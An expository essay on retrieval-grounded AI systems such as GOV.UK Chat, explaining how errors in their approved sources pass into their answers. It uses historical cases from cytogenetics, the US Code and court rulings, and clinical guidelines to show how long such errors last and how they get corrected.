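# Grounded AI and the errors of its approved sources

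## What grounded AI is and why its correctness depends on curators

A grounded AI system answers questions from documents that someone has supplied, and cites them in its answers. It uses a language model, a program that produces text after training on a very large body of writing. The model can also answer without documents, using what it learned in training (its model memory). When it learned little about a subject, it may still produce a fluent but false sentence, an error that engineers call hallucination. Grounding is the usual remedy. Most grounded systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a method from 2020 in which software finds relevant passages and the model writes its answer from them.

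Often the system may use only documents or websites on an approved list. The people who draw up the list and the people who write the texts on it both count as curators. Their choices largely determine how accurate the answers can be. A system that faithfully restates a tax office's guidance will repeat any errors in it until someone at the tax office corrects the page.

### One question from start to finish

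GOV.UK Chat is a chatbot that uses the British government's website to answer questions. Suppose a user asks it, "How do I apply for a UTR?" A UTR is the number that identifies a taxpayer in Britain. The example comes from *DSIT*, the Government Digital Service's official record on the chatbot from October 2025. *DSIT* and the agency's later engineering account, *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), describe how the chatbot gets from a question to an answer.

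Staff choose the documents long before anyone types the question. GOV.UK holds more than 700,000 pages. A filter removes whole types of document that are likely to contain personal data, along with material the team considers unsuitable for a chatbot, leaving about 100,000 pages. By then, the page on tax registration has passed through two curators, the department that published it and the chatbot team that kept pages of its type.

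Software then splits the pages at their headings into roughly 700,000 passages. It converts each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and stores the embeddings in a searchable index. The team also chooses where to split the pages. If a rule sits under one heading and its exception under another, a search can return the rule without the exception. The team stores each passage with its parent headings to keep some of the context.

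A model first sorts the question by type, such as a greeting, a request for advice or a question about guidance. Each type is handled differently, using a set of responses that the team defined in advance. The UTR question goes on to the search, where software also turns it into an embedding and finds the passages whose embeddings are closest. A second ranking then reorders these passages using weights for each type of document. Data scientists and content designers worked out the weights together so that current and relevant material would rank higher. If two pages conflict, the weights may determine which one the model sees.

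The model receives the question, the chosen passages and an instruction to answer only from GOV.UK guidance and ignore its training data. The instruction doesn't erase what the model learned in training, so the model can still draw on it. Still, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) report in their review, *When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails*, that models tend to rely on retrieved text whether or not it is true, and that most RAG methods assume outside sources are reliable and do not check them. The designers also chose to have the chatbot give a partial answer when the website covers only part of a question.

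Finally, another language model pass screens the draft for tone, quality and unwanted advice, and the user gets the answer with links to the pages it cites. A reader can follow a link to confirm that the page supports the sentence, but it is harder to know whether the model took the sentence from that page. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) ran a small open model with eight billion parameters on simple factual questions, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, and swapped pieces of its internal activity between the two runs to find what triggers a citation. The decision to cite depended heavily on shallow cues, such as the same name appearing in both the question and the document. A model can therefore answer from memory and attach a source that happens to agree. They tested only one model, and larger ones may work differently.

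Whenever a department publishes or changes a page, the publishing software sends the new version to the index, so a correction reaches the chatbot with little further work. But the automated tests compare answers with pages, so only the subject experts who review samples of the output are well placed to notice that a page itself is wrong.

### Closed collections, enforced lists and mere preferences

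GOV.UK Chat uses a closed collection, so it can search only the passages in its own index. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, measured how much this kind of restriction reduces coverage. They put 287 questions to a University of Iceland service that answers questions about the European Union, once with a closed collection of about 670 expert-written articles and once with open web search. Reviewers found that the service addressed the question 91.5% of the time with web search and 48.5% of the time with the closed collection. The articles dated from 2011 to 2013, and when they didn't cover a point, the model's answer usually noted the gap.

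An enforced list of allowed websites is looser. The system searches the live web, but the search tool returns results only from sites on the list. OpenAI's tool allows up to 100 domains, according to the developer guide *Web search*, whose sample code limits a question about the diabetes drug semaglutide to PubMed, ClinicalTrials.gov, the World Health Organization and two American health agencies. The curator approves publishers without seeing most of their pages, so anything an agency posts later is approved automatically, as are any outdated pages it hasn't taken down. There can also be more than one curator. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a single request can narrow the list that an organisation has set but cannot widen it.

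The weakest form of grounding is an instruction in the prompt to prefer certain sites. Einarsson and colleagues also tested this, running their questions through web search with and without a list of trusted domains in the prompt. Including the list raised the share of citations that went to listed domains from 12% to 21%, so most still went elsewhere.

A product's labels are a poor guide to which kind of restriction it has. For example, Google Cloud's *Google Search tool* has a setting named "Preferred domains", but according to its description, the setting restricts results to the domains entered.

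### Supported by the source, and false

Groundedness is the degree to which an answer's cited documents support it, whether or not those documents are true. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed a precise test in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. A statement *s* is attributable to the cited passages *P* if an ordinary listener would agree to the sentence "According to *P*, *s*". They deliberately left truth out of the definition and wrote that evaluators would have to assess the source's quality separately.

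Human cells have 46 chromosomes, but in 1955 the standard works on human biology gave the number as 48. A grounded system with those works as its approved list would have told a student "48" and linked to the right page. This wrong answer would have passed the test because it matched the page.

*History and evolution of cytogenetics* (Ferguson-Smith, 2015) describes how the error arose. The zoologist Theophilus Painter settled on 48 chromosomes in the early 1920s, although he noted in 1923 that his best cells showed only 46. At least 40 studies over the next 33 years confirmed 48. Then Tjio and Levan (1956), in *The Chromosome Number of Man*, used a better method of spreading the chromosomes apart and counted them in 265 dividing cells from four embryos. All but four cells had 46.

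No groundedness score could have caught this, because the score only measures how well the source supports the answer. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a tool that rates an answer from 0 to 1 against reference texts that the customer supplies. The tool labels these texts "facts", whatever they contain. In one example, the false statement that Brad Pitt starred in *Titanic* lowers the score to 0.54 because no supplied text supports it. If a supplied text had listed Pitt in the cast, the statement would have counted as grounded. Yet the documentation describes the score as an indication of "overall accuracy".

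Groundedness is popular with developers partly because it is easy to measure. Evaluation software from Databricks, a data company, can test groundedness without a reference answer, but to test correctness it needs an answer that somebody has already established. Organisations can blur the difference between the two. The Government Digital Service lists groundedness and factual accuracy as separate criteria for its chatbot, but it defines factual accuracy as agreement with GOV.UK sources, so an answer that repeats an error from a GOV.UK page would meet both.

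### How source errors become answer errors

A short formula connects the accuracy of the source to the accuracy of the answers:

P(correct) = a·f + (1 − a)·r

Here *a* is the share of questions on which the source is right, *f* is the chance that the model answers correctly when the source is right, and *r* is the chance that the model answers correctly when the source is wrong. The formula excludes questions that the system declines to answer.

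With the illustrative values *a* = 0.92, *f* = 0.98 and *r* = 0.10, the first term is 0.9016 and the second is 0.008, so the system is right about 91% of the time. Roughly four in five of the wrong answers trace back to errors in the source, and the rest to the model's mishandling of a sound source. If the model follows its source perfectly, so that *f* = 1 and *r* = 0, accuracy is exactly 92%, the same as the source's, and only better sources can raise it.

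Giving the model more freedom to overrule its source would raise *r*, but it would also lower *f*, because the model will sometimes overrule a source that is right. Sound sources are far more common than unsound ones, so even a small drop in *f* matters. At *a* = 0.92, a model that gets 2% of the sound cases wrong must correct more than 23% of the unsound ones to do better than plain copying. If the source is right 99% of the time, no value of *r* is high enough to offset that 2%. Strict adherence is therefore a sensible policy when the reference is good, but the case for it weakens as the reference gets worse.

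The share *a* depends on what people ask as well as on what the reference contains. A reference with a low standing error share, meaning few of its statements are wrong at a given moment, can still mislead many people if one of its errors is about a common question.

The formula also ignores differences in how wrong answers spread. Suppose a thousand people each consult a different independent adviser, and each adviser is wrong 9% of the time. On a given question, about 90 people get a bad answer, and the bad answers differ. Taking the majority view of three advisers cuts the risk to about 2%. If the thousand people instead ask a grounded system about a point on which its source is wrong, then with *r* = 0.10 about 900 of them get a wrong answer, most likely the same one. Asking again does not help much, and comparing answers with a neighbour makes the error look confirmed. Human experts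 are not fully independent either, as the 40 studies that found 48 chromosomes show, but a shared source makes the dependence close to total.

### Why people restrict sources anyway

The alternatives also have failings. One is that a model working from memory can make up a reference or a web address. *About GOV.UK Chat*, the page that introduces the chatbot to users, describes restricting it to official guidance as part of a design to minimise hallucination. Einarsson and colleagues judge that fabricated references have become less common as models have improved, so this reason for grounding is weaker than it was a few years ago.

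Bad web pages are a more lasting problem. In the Icelandic test, reviewers flagged at least one cited source in 35% of the web-search answers they examined, and 87 of the 110 flags were for untrustworthiness. Einarsson and colleagues also describe a journalist who planted a false claim on a personal page and saw mainstream AI assistants repeat it within a day. When the closed collection did address a question, reviewers rated 89% of its answers factually accurate, compared with 85% for web search, a difference that could be due to chance. The study provides less information about errors in the vetted articles, because the form let reviewers flag those articles as outdated but not as untrustworthy.

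An organisation that answers the public may also have to defend what it told them, legally or otherwise, and text that its own staff reviewed is easier to defend than unreviewed search results. New York City's chatbot for businesses told firms to break the law, which Einarsson and colleagues cite as a familiar risk of the technology. Citizens who consult a public service expect the institution to take responsibility for its facts.

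Traceability may be the best argument for grounding, because it makes errors easier to correct. When an answer links to its source, a reader can find the faulty sentence and the publisher can change it. Removing a mistake from a model's memory is much harder. *AI Insights*, a British government guide updated in December 2025, notes that making a trained model unlearn a piece of data is expensive, while deleting a document from a RAG system is easy.

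The one drawback Einarsson and colleagues identify is that an approved list concentrates editorial power in whoever maintains it. They recommend measuring and disclosing the quality of cited sources, but they do not recommend restriction.

### Lock-in

Every large reference contains ordinary errors, and correcting them takes time. The correction lag, counted here from the moment a statement becomes wrong, can be long for mundane reasons, such as when a committee knows about the mistake but meets only every second year. Lock-in occurs only when an error persists because reliance on the source weakens the process that would have corrected it. The test is whether somebody would have found and fixed the error sooner if people had relied on the source less.

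The accepted count of 48 human chromosomes stood for 33 years, and much of that time was spent waiting for a better method, because chromosomes were extremely difficult to count with the techniques available before the 1950s. But there was already evidence for 46, which people took for a fault in their slides because they trusted the accepted number. Tjio and Levan report that another team, working on liver cells the previous spring, had repeatedly counted 46 and stopped its study because it could not find "all the 48". They also thought that an excellent photograph in a 1953 book fitted 46 better than 48.

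Lock-in can lower *a* over time. Suppose 2% of a reference's statements become wrong each year and each stays wrong for four years. The share of wrong statements settles near 8%, which gives the 0.92 used above if people's questions are spread evenly across the reference. If reliance on the system doubled the time errors last to eight years, that share would rise to about 16% and the accuracy of the answers would fall from 91% to 84%, with no change in the model.

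Whether grounded systems lengthen the lag in this way is an empirical question. Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reported that some users underestimated or dismissed the risk of inaccurate answers because of the credibility of the GOV.UK brand. This is early evidence of misplaced confidence in a chatbot. The experiment did not measure whether the same confidence also made people less likely to question the underlying pages, which would be evidence of lock-in.

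## Errors in statute books and court rulings since 1874

Law is a good place to look for lock-in because courts must follow certain texts. Libraries also keep the old editions, so historians can date an error and find out who caught it.

A legal code is a jurisdiction's statutes arranged by subject. Legislatures pass acts one at a time, and a single act may amend a dozen earlier ones on unrelated matters. The United States government prints every act in order of passage in the Statutes at Large. Editors then sort the general and permanent provisions into the titles of the United States Code, work in the amendments and remove what Congress has repealed. Most lawyers read the Code and seldom open the Statutes at Large, so the editors curate the law that lawyers read, much as a chatbot team curates its index.

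### Legal evidence and prima facie evidence

The Code's titles differ in legal standing. Under section 204 of title 1, reproduced in Justia's *2024 U.S. Code* (2024), a title that Congress has itself enacted as law is "legal evidence" of the law. Congress repeals the older acts that such a title restates, so the title's wording is the law. Every other title establishes the law only "prima facie", which means that courts presume it is accurate, but anyone can rebut that presumption by producing the original act. Congress has enacted 27 of the 54 titles as law, but those 27 make up only about a quarter of the text, according to *Positive Law Codification* (2026), a presentation by the Office of the Law Revision Counsel, the House of Representatives office that maintains the Code.

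The weaker status dates from a compromise. Congress's first attempt at a code, the Revised Statutes of 1874, repealed the acts it replaced and contained many errors. In the 1920s the House passed a new code that would also have repealed the original acts, but the Senate objected. The Code of 1926 was therefore only presumed to state the law correctly, and the original acts remained in force. Roy Fitzgerald, who chaired the House committee responsible, asked in a note to the code's users, "Is this great Code free from error?" He urged them to report any omission or misstatement, because errors would be easier to fix before Congress repealed the older laws.

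*Interpreting Code* (2024) summarises recent scholarship on how codifiers move provisions, insert headings and draft new text. A provision's placement can matter as much as its wording. The Volokh Conspiracy's *When Key Features of a Federal Law Don't Appear in the Main Text* discusses *Wilson v. Hussman*, a lawsuit over alleged child abuse from around 1978. The main text of the relevant section appears to abolish any time limit for such suits. But the 2022 act that made the change applied it only to claims that had not already expired, and the Code prints that restriction in a note below the section.

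### The clause that disappeared in 1874

Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1871 because state officials in the South were violating people's rights, or letting others do so, and going unpunished. Its first section, now section 1983 of title 42, lets people sue state officials who violate their constitutional rights. As enacted, it made those officials liable despite any state "law, statute, ordinance, regulation, custom, or usage" to the contrary. The Revised Statutes of 1874 omitted the words about contrary state law.

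Nearly a century later, in *Pierson v. Ray* (1967), which arose from the arrest of civil rights protesters in Mississippi, the Supreme Court held that police officers could defend themselves by showing that they had acted in good faith. The remaining text did not mention such defences, which existed in the common law, the rules that judges develop case by case. The Court reasoned that Congress would have specifically said so if it had meant to abolish them. It later turned this defence into qualified immunity, under which an official who violates the Constitution pays no damages unless the violated right was already "clearly established". This usually requires an earlier case with very similar facts.

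Alexander Reinert (2023), in *Qualified Immunity's Flawed Foundation*, argued that Congress had used the missing clause to rule out the defences that *Pierson* read into the statute. Immunities for state officials came mostly from state common law, and Senator Allen Thurman, who opposed the 1871 bill, understood "custom or usage" to mean common law. Reinert also made an argument that doesn't depend on the clause. He attacked the premise that statutes should be read narrowly when they depart from the common law. He found that courts before 1871 had used that rule to protect people's existing claims, and never to add a defence to a new right.

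The clause is missing from the Code, so a reader has to look for it in volume 17 of the Statutes at Large. Reinert wrote that courts and scholars had overlooked its importance, but they knew it existed. Jaicomo and Nelson (2026), in *Section 1983 (Still) Displaces Qualified Immunity*, counted at least eleven Supreme Court majority opinions that had quoted or discussed it. The protesters' lawyers pointed to it in their *Pierson* brief, but the Court's opinion did not mention it. In *Butz v. Economou* (1978), the Court quoted the original statute, including the clause, while remarking that the statute "said nothing about immunity for state officials". The justices had the right text, but by then *Pierson* was settled precedent, and they read the statute in light of it.

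Judges soon discussed Reinert's article in their opinions, but it did not change the law. Willett (2023) wrote a federal appeals court's ruling in *Rogers v. Jarrett*, the case of a Texas prisoner hit on the head by a collapsing barn ceiling. The court ruled for the prison staff, partly on grounds of qualified immunity. In a separate opinion, Willett called the new arguments "game-changing" and added that only the Supreme Court could act on them. The prisoner asked the Court to do so in the *Rogers Petition* (2023), but it declined to hear the case. In *Price v. Montgomery County*, a case about the immunity of prosecutors, Sotomayor (2024) cited Reinert's research as a reason to apply that immunity "sparingly", but she did not call for its abolition.

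The main objection is that the clause is no longer law, however it came to be dropped, because Congress itself enacted the Revised Statutes of 1874 and repealed the acts they replaced. William Baude, a law professor who thinks qualified immunity has little legal basis, made this argument in *Codifiers' Errors and 42 U.S.C. 1983*, published in The Volokh Conspiracy. Title 42 is only prima facie evidence of the law, but the binding text for this provision is the Revised Statutes, which omit the clause. Reinert concedes the point and relies on the clause only as evidence of what Congress intended.

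The same revisers also added two words to the section, probably by mistake, so that it protects rights secured by the Constitution "and laws". In *Maine v. Thiboutot* (1980) the Supreme Court enforced the added words as written, and people can now use the section to enforce many ordinary federal statutes. Baude argued that if courts must honour an accidental addition, they presumably must honour an accidental deletion too.

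Jaicomo and Nelson, who work for the Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns against qualified immunity, reply that the deletion was deliberate and did not change the law's meaning. They show that nineteenth-century legislatures added such clauses to stop judges from interpreting a new statute to fit older law. The clause reinforced the words "shall be liable" without adding to them, so codifiers could safely cut it to save space. The three revisers had to condense more than 13,000 pages into fewer than 2,700. They also cut near-identical clauses from the civil rights acts of 1866 and 1870, which makes a mistake unlikely. Their instructions required them to explain any substantive change in the margin, and beside this section they printed only a reference to the original act.

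Congress then hired another lawyer, Thomas Durant, to reverse any changes of meaning. He made well over a hundred corrections but did not change this section. The House met two nights a week to look for remaining changes. One member compared the old and new versions of the civil rights provisions aloud, and no one objected. In at least one other statute, on bankruptcy, Congress restored a similar clause that the revisers had removed.

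This is good evidence that the cut was deliberate, but weaker evidence that Congress considered its effect. Jaicomo and Nelson acknowledge that they found no sign of anyone examining this particular deletion. The Senate passed the whole revision after a few minutes' discussion, and *A Textualist Response to Two Texts* (2025) describes congressional review of codifiers' changes in general as cursory. The Supreme Court has not always regarded such clauses as superfluous. In 1883 it called the one cut from the 1866 act "a very important clause", although it thought the remaining text preserved the law's corrective character. In 1968, however, it called the omission "immaterial".

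Even if Jaicomo and Nelson are right about 1874, the edit did damage later. The revisers may have kept the rule intact for readers who knew the background, but they removed the sentence that would have answered the question in 1967. By then judges no longer shared that background, and they took the sentence's absence as evidence of what the statute meant. A summary can be accurate when it is written and still mislead later readers who bring different questions to it.

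The omission had gone uncorrected for 149 years when Reinert's article appeared, and it remains uncorrected. Congress passed acts in 1875 and 1877 to correct errors in the revision, but neither restored the clause. *Brief of the Institute for Justice as Amicus Curiae Supporting Petitioner* (Jaicomo and Bidwell, 2025) raised the clause before the Supreme Court again, in a case brought by the National Rifle Association. The Court declined to hear that case in February 2026 (Foretek, *Supreme Court Won't Review NRA's Qualified Immunity Case*, 2026). A month later, it granted qualified immunity to a Vermont police officer (Bloomberg Government, *Justices Reverse Appeals Court on Qualified Immunity for Officer*, 2026).

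### Section 92 and the misplaced quotation marks

The second codification error ended better because the original act was still in force. In 1916 Congress allowed national banks in places with no more than 5,000 inhabitants to sell insurance. The first edition of the Code included the provision as section 92 of title 12. The editors left it out of the 1952 edition, stating in a note that Congress had repealed it in 1918, and later editions repeated the omission.

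The editors' reason was the punctuation of the 1916 act. The act mainly amended the Federal Reserve Act, but it also restated section 5202 of the Revised Statutes, which limits how much a national bank may owe. Quotation marks opened before the new text of section 5202 and did not close until several paragraphs after it, including the one on insurance. Read literally, the punctuation made the insurance rule part of section 5202. Congress rewrote section 5202 in 1918 without the insurance rule, so if the rule had been part of that section, it was no longer law.

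The Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, continued to apply the provision, and Congress amended it in 1982, although it was not in the Code. In 1986 the Comptroller let a bank based in Portland, Oregon, sell insurance to customers nationwide from its branch in the town of Banks, population 489. Insurance agents sued, arguing that the law allowed sales only to local customers. The trial judge noticed that the provision was missing from the Code but assumed that it was valid. The agents had not argued that it was no longer law, but the appeals court raised the question itself, asked for further briefs and ruled two to one in 1992 that Congress had repealed the provision in 1918.

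The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling in *U.S. National Bank of Oregon v. Independent Insurance Agents* (1993). Justice David Souter wrote that Title 12 was only prima facie evidence of the law, so the provision's absence from the Code was not conclusive and the Court had to look to the Statutes at Large. He then compared the acts of 1913, 1916 and 1918. The 1916 act amended sections of the Federal Reserve Act in order, and the insurance paragraph came between its amendments to sections 13 and 14. In the original 1913 act, section 13 already included a restatement of section 5202, followed by a paragraph on the business of the Federal Reserve banks, and the 1916 act kept that arrangement. Neither that paragraph nor the one on insurance concerned the limit on bank debt in section 5202.

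Only the punctuation supported the opposite reading, and Souter judged that the act's structure, language and subject matter outweighed it. He concluded that someone who did not understand the law's design had misplaced the quotation marks. The insurance rule belonged to section 13 of the Federal Reserve Act, which the 1918 act had not amended, so it had been in force all along. The Code's editors have since restored it.

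The correction came 41 years after the 1952 edition. The error did little harm in that time because the regulator and the banks relied on their own knowledge of the law rather than on the Code. It became dangerous when judges read the text closely but trusted its punctuation. A grounded system with the 1988 edition as its only source would have told a small-town bank that its authority to sell insurance had ended 70 years earlier, and would have linked to the editors' note as support.

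### A statistic that became a precedent

Courts also make statements of fact, and other courts repeat them. In *McKune v. Lile* (2002) the Supreme Court considered a Kansas prison programme that required sex offenders to admit their past crimes. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four of the nine justices, referred to a "frightening and high" risk of reoffending, citing an estimate that as many as 80% of untreated offenders commit new offences. A year later, in *Smith v. Doe*, he repeated the phrase for a majority of the Court, which held that Alaska could apply its sex offender registration law to people convicted before the law existed.

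Ira Ellman, a law professor, and Tara Ellman traced the figure in *"Frightening and High"* (2015). Kennedy had taken it from a 1988 Justice Department manual for people who treat sex offenders in prison, which the federal government had cited in its brief. The manual's source was a 1986 article in *Psychology Today*, a popular magazine, co-written by a counsellor who ran a treatment programme in Oregon. The article stated the 80% figure in one sentence, with no data or reference. *McKune* quoted the manual's caveat, "Even if both of these figures are exaggerated", before comparing treated and untreated offenders. *Smith v. Doe* repeated only the alarming phrase "frightening and high", without the caveat.

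In November 2003, months after *Smith v. Doe*, the Justice Department's statisticians published better figures on 9,691 male sex offenders released from prisons in 15 states in 1994. Police rearrested 5.3% of them for another sex crime within three years. Arrests undercount offences because many victims never report them, and three years is a short period, but neither limitation supports the 80% figure, which was not based on any study.

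Ellman and Ellman found the phrase "frightening and high" in 91 judicial opinions and in briefs from 101 cases, though those counts don't show how many outcomes depended on it. Repetition made the claim look authoritative when it wasn't, as happened with the 40 studies that found 48 chromosomes. A judge who checked the citation would find a Supreme Court opinion, and behind that a government manual, but would have to check the manual's own source to reach the magazine.

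No one tested the claim at trial, where the opposing side could have called a witness to challenge it. The Ellmans' article appeared twelve years after *Smith v. Doe*, and the ruling still stands, but lower courts can work around it. In *Does v. Snyder* (2016), a federal appeals court cited evidence that casts doubt on the claim, found Michigan's restrictions harsher than Alaska's had been, and barred the state from applying them retroactively.

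### How the law corrects itself

Appeal is the fastest remedy. It corrected the 1992 ruling on section 92 in little more than a year. But it needs a losing party with the money and motive to continue, and the court reviews only what is in dispute. The insurance agents did not dispute that section 92 existed until the judges raised the question, and nobody in *McKune* had disputed the 80% figure.

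Once the highest court has ruled, only that court can overrule the decision. It is reluctant to overturn its readings of statutes, on the theory that Congress can amend the statute if it disagrees. Still, Reinert cites a count of eighty such reversals in under thirty years, including one on section 1983 itself. In 1961 the Court held that cities could not be sued under the section. It reversed that ruling 17 years later, in 1978, after going back to the debates of 1871 and concluding that it had misread them.

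Congress could restore the 1871 clause, or rule out its effect, with a one-sentence amendment. The Office of the Law Revision Counsel drafts follow-up bills to correct routine codification errors in newly enacted titles. But these bills compete with other legislation for time, and the office prefers to start new codification projects in uncontroversial areas of law, which excludes police liability. Scholars scrutinize contested provisions more closely, but corrections to them are harder to get through Congress.

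None of these remedies helps a reader who doesn't know about the correction. An overruled opinion stays in the law reports as the court issued it. Lawyers therefore use citators, services that list later decisions citing a case and flag those that overrule or criticise it. The best known are Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite. The law librarian Paul Hellyer compared them in *Evaluating Shepard's, KeyCite, and BCite for Case Validation Accuracy* (2018), using 357 instances in which at least one of the three had marked a later case as treating an earlier one negatively. Shepard's and KeyCite each missed or mislabelled about a third of the negative treatments, and BCite more than two thirds.

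Those rates come from the 2018 products and a sample of cases in which something had gone wrong, so they don't measure how often a random lookup fails. Also in 2018, KeyCite's publisher added a warning for the harder problem of cases that have not been overruled but rely on one that has. Missing flags matter more now that AI legal research tools sometimes cite overruled law. No citator would have caught the error in *Smith v. Doe*, because citators track whether a ruling is still law, not whether its facts are true.

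Judges who disagree with a ruling can also publish their reasons in the same volume, where anyone who looks up the ruling will find them. Few reference works have anything similar. In *Betts v. Brady*, decided in June 1942, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that states did not have to provide a lawyer for every poor defendant facing a serious charge. Smith Betts, a Maryland farm worker, had asked for a lawyer at his robbery trial, and the judge had refused. Justice Hugo Black wrote a dissent and attached a survey of state law. He reported that 35 states already gave poor defendants a lawyer in serious cases, by law or settled practice. The majority had also surveyed the states and concluded that the states did not regard a lawyer as essential to a fair trial.

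*Betts* still required a lawyer when special circumstances would make a trial without one unfair, and after 1950 the Court apparently found such circumstances in every case where it considered the question. Clarence Gideon defended himself at his Florida trial for breaking into a pool hall, and the jury convicted him. He sent the Court a handwritten petition from prison. Twenty-two states filed a brief supporting him, and only two sided with Florida. In March 1963 the Court unanimously overruled *Betts* in *Gideon v. Wainwright*. Black wrote the opinion, which agreed with the 22 states that *Betts* had been "an anachronism when handed down". Gideon had a lawyer at his second trial, and the jury acquitted him.

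The reversal came 20 years and nine months after the ruling. The dissent's share of the credit is uncertain, since Black was still on the Court and most states had moved toward his position without being required to. But the dissent put the evidence against *Betts* on record the day the case was decided, so lawyers challenging the rule did not have to discover it. Other dissents have not led to a reversal so far. In *Pierson*, Justice William Douglas objected to extending immunity to judges, on the ground that Congress had meant "any person" to include them, but judges are still immune from such suits for damages.

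## How clinical guidelines go wrong and how long correction takes

Medical bodies often plan to review their guidelines on a schedule, whereas courts reconsider a rule only when someone brings the right case. Medical bodies also publish dated versions, which researchers have compared to measure how quickly medical advice goes out of date.

### From question to recommendation

A clinical guideline is a set of recommendations on how to prevent, diagnose or treat a condition. Specialist societies write many of them, and government agencies write others. Two Italian paediatric societies used a typical modern method for *Guidelines on diagnosis and management of gastroesophageal reflux disease*, which covers acid reflux in children. Their panel began with a set of questions, each naming the patients, the test or treatment, the alternative and the outcomes. It searched for studies on each question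 and rated the quality of the evidence using GRADE, a common grading system. The panel members then scored each draft recommendation, which passed if more than 80% of them gave it at least 7 points. All 40 passed, 26 as strong and 14 as weak. The panel plans to update the guideline every five years, or earlier if substantial new evidence appears.

Of the 227 guidelines covered by *Improvement of Clinical Practice Guideline Appraisal by Human Experts and AI Agents*, 78% relied on systematic reviews, which collect and assess all the research on a question, but only 34% set a timeline for updates. The evidence behind recommendations is often thin as well. The top evidence grade in heart guidelines requires several randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance, or a pooled analysis of such trials. In 76 heart guidelines from 2013 to 2024, 14% of recommendations had evidence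 of that grade and 46% rested on expert opinion, according to *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology and American Heart Association guidelines*.

Guidelines are also behind the research when they are published. *Up‐to‐dateness of German patient versions of clinical practice guidelines* reports a median of 25 months between literature search and publication for the German guidelines in its sample, and 36 months for the versions written for patients. Old guidelines don't automatically expire, either. The *2016 AHA/ACC Guideline on the Management of Patients With Lower Extremity Peripheral Artery Disease* states that the American heart societies' guidelines count as current until the societies update or replace them. An approved list that admits only current guidelines can therefore include very old ones.

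### How long recommendations last

*Validity of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality clinical practice guidelines* (Shekelle et al., 2001) checked 17 guidelines that a US government agency still had in circulation. For this early study of outdated guidelines, the researchers surveyed the original panel members and searched for newer evidence. They found that seven guidelines needed a major update, six needed a minor one and three were still valid; they reached no decision on one. They estimated that about half of such guidelines are outdated after 5.8 years, and advised checking each one every three years. The agency's summary, AHRQ (2002), concluded that almost half of the guidelines should be withdrawn.

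A guideline can contain dozens of recommendations, and the whole document needs an update if even a few are out of date, so researchers in Spain tracked recommendations individually. They sampled 113 from four national guidelines, on depression, prostate cancer, stroke and childhood obesity, and searched the literature again about four years after the original searches. They estimated that 92% of the recommendations were still valid after one year, 81% after three and 78% after four.

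"Needs updating" is a loose standard, however. The Spanish team found 25 recommendations that needed an update, but new evidence changed the direction of only one, on drugs for depression. Most of the important new studies changed the quality of the evidence behind a recommendation. The clinicians and the methodologist who judged the studies also agreed poorly on which were important enough to trigger an update.

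Neuman, Goldstein and colleagues (2014) compared successive versions of 11 American heart guidelines. They started with 619 recommendations of the strongest kind, which tell doctors to carry out a procedure or give a treatment. The next versions kept 80% of these, downgraded or reversed 9% and omitted 11%. They kept 90.5% of the recommendations backed by several randomised trials, but only 73.7% of those based on opinion.

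If a grounded system's index still holds the older version of a guideline, a search can return a recommendation that the new version dropped, and the new version may contain no sentence that contradicts it.

Systematic reviews, which many guidelines depend on, go out of date at a similar pace. Shojania and colleagues (2007), in *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?*, followed 100 reviews until new evidence substantially changed a main result or raised a concern that would affect treatment. The median time was 5.5 years, but 23% of the reviews reached that point in under two years. For 7%, the new evidence had appeared before the review was published.

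*A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) identified 396 medical reversals in 3,017 trials. A medical reversal occurs when a randomised trial finds that an established practice is no better than an older or lesser treatment. Reversals made up 13% of all the trials, but 24% of the 1,644 that tested an established practice. The other 1,373 tested new treatments, so there was no established practice to reverse.

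This does not mean that a quarter of medicine is wrong, because researchers have more reason to test practices they already doubt, and leading journals may prefer surprising results. Systematic reviews had confirmed only 53% of the 396 reversals. For the rest, the reviews were inconclusive or did not exist.

Reversals rarely appear in guidelines. Gholami, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines*, compared versions of 129 guidelines on digestive and liver disease published over 30 years and found only 11 reversals. Yet *An Analysis of 5 Years of Randomized Trials in Gastroenterology and Hepatology* identified 52 medical reversals in six journals in the same specialty over five years. Some of the gap arises because Gholami and colleagues excluded any recommendation that the new version replaced with another treatment, and because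 many common practices never appear in a guideline.

Guidelines can also be slow to respond to a negative trial. *Positive single-center randomized trials and subsequent multicenter randomized trials* covers intensive-care treatments that had reduced deaths in a trial at one hospital. Guideline panels had endorsed seven of these treatments on that basis. Larger trials later found no effect on deaths, but five of the seven were still in the guidelines as suggestions. A panel may have other grounds for keeping a treatment, so not all five are clearly errors.

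### Putting babies to sleep on their fronts

Between 1943 and 1988, books on baby care advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts. The advice came from untested theory, and one reason for it was a fear that a baby lying on its back would choke on vomit. Benjamin Spock, the best-known author of such books, gave that reason in editions from the 1950s onward.

In *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome* (2005), Ruth Gilbert, Georgia Salanti and colleagues compared the advice to put babies to sleep on their fronts with the research available at the time. They pooled studies of cot death, the sudden and unexplained death of an apparently healthy baby, in order of publication. By 1970, the combined results already showed that the odds of cot death were about 2.9 times as high for babies sleeping on their fronts as for those on their backs. The evidence was thin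 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 7.47) but statistically significant, and no comparable evidence supported the theory that babies sleeping on their backs might choke.

The people who eventually changed the advice mostly worked from local observations. David Davies reported in 1985 that cot death was rare in Hong Kong, where babies usually slept on their backs. In Adelaide, the paediatrician Susan Beal visited the homes of bereaved families and came to suspect the sleeping position. In the Netherlands, the paediatrician Guus de Jonge noticed that cot deaths had risen after parents began putting babies to sleep on their fronts in the early 1970s, and in 1987 he began a campaign against the practice. A study in Bristol, on which Gilbert also worked, confirmed the risk in 1990. The British government launched its "Back to Sleep" campaign at the end of 1991, and the American Academy of Pediatrics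 changed its advice in 1992. Cot deaths in Britain fell by more than half within a few years.

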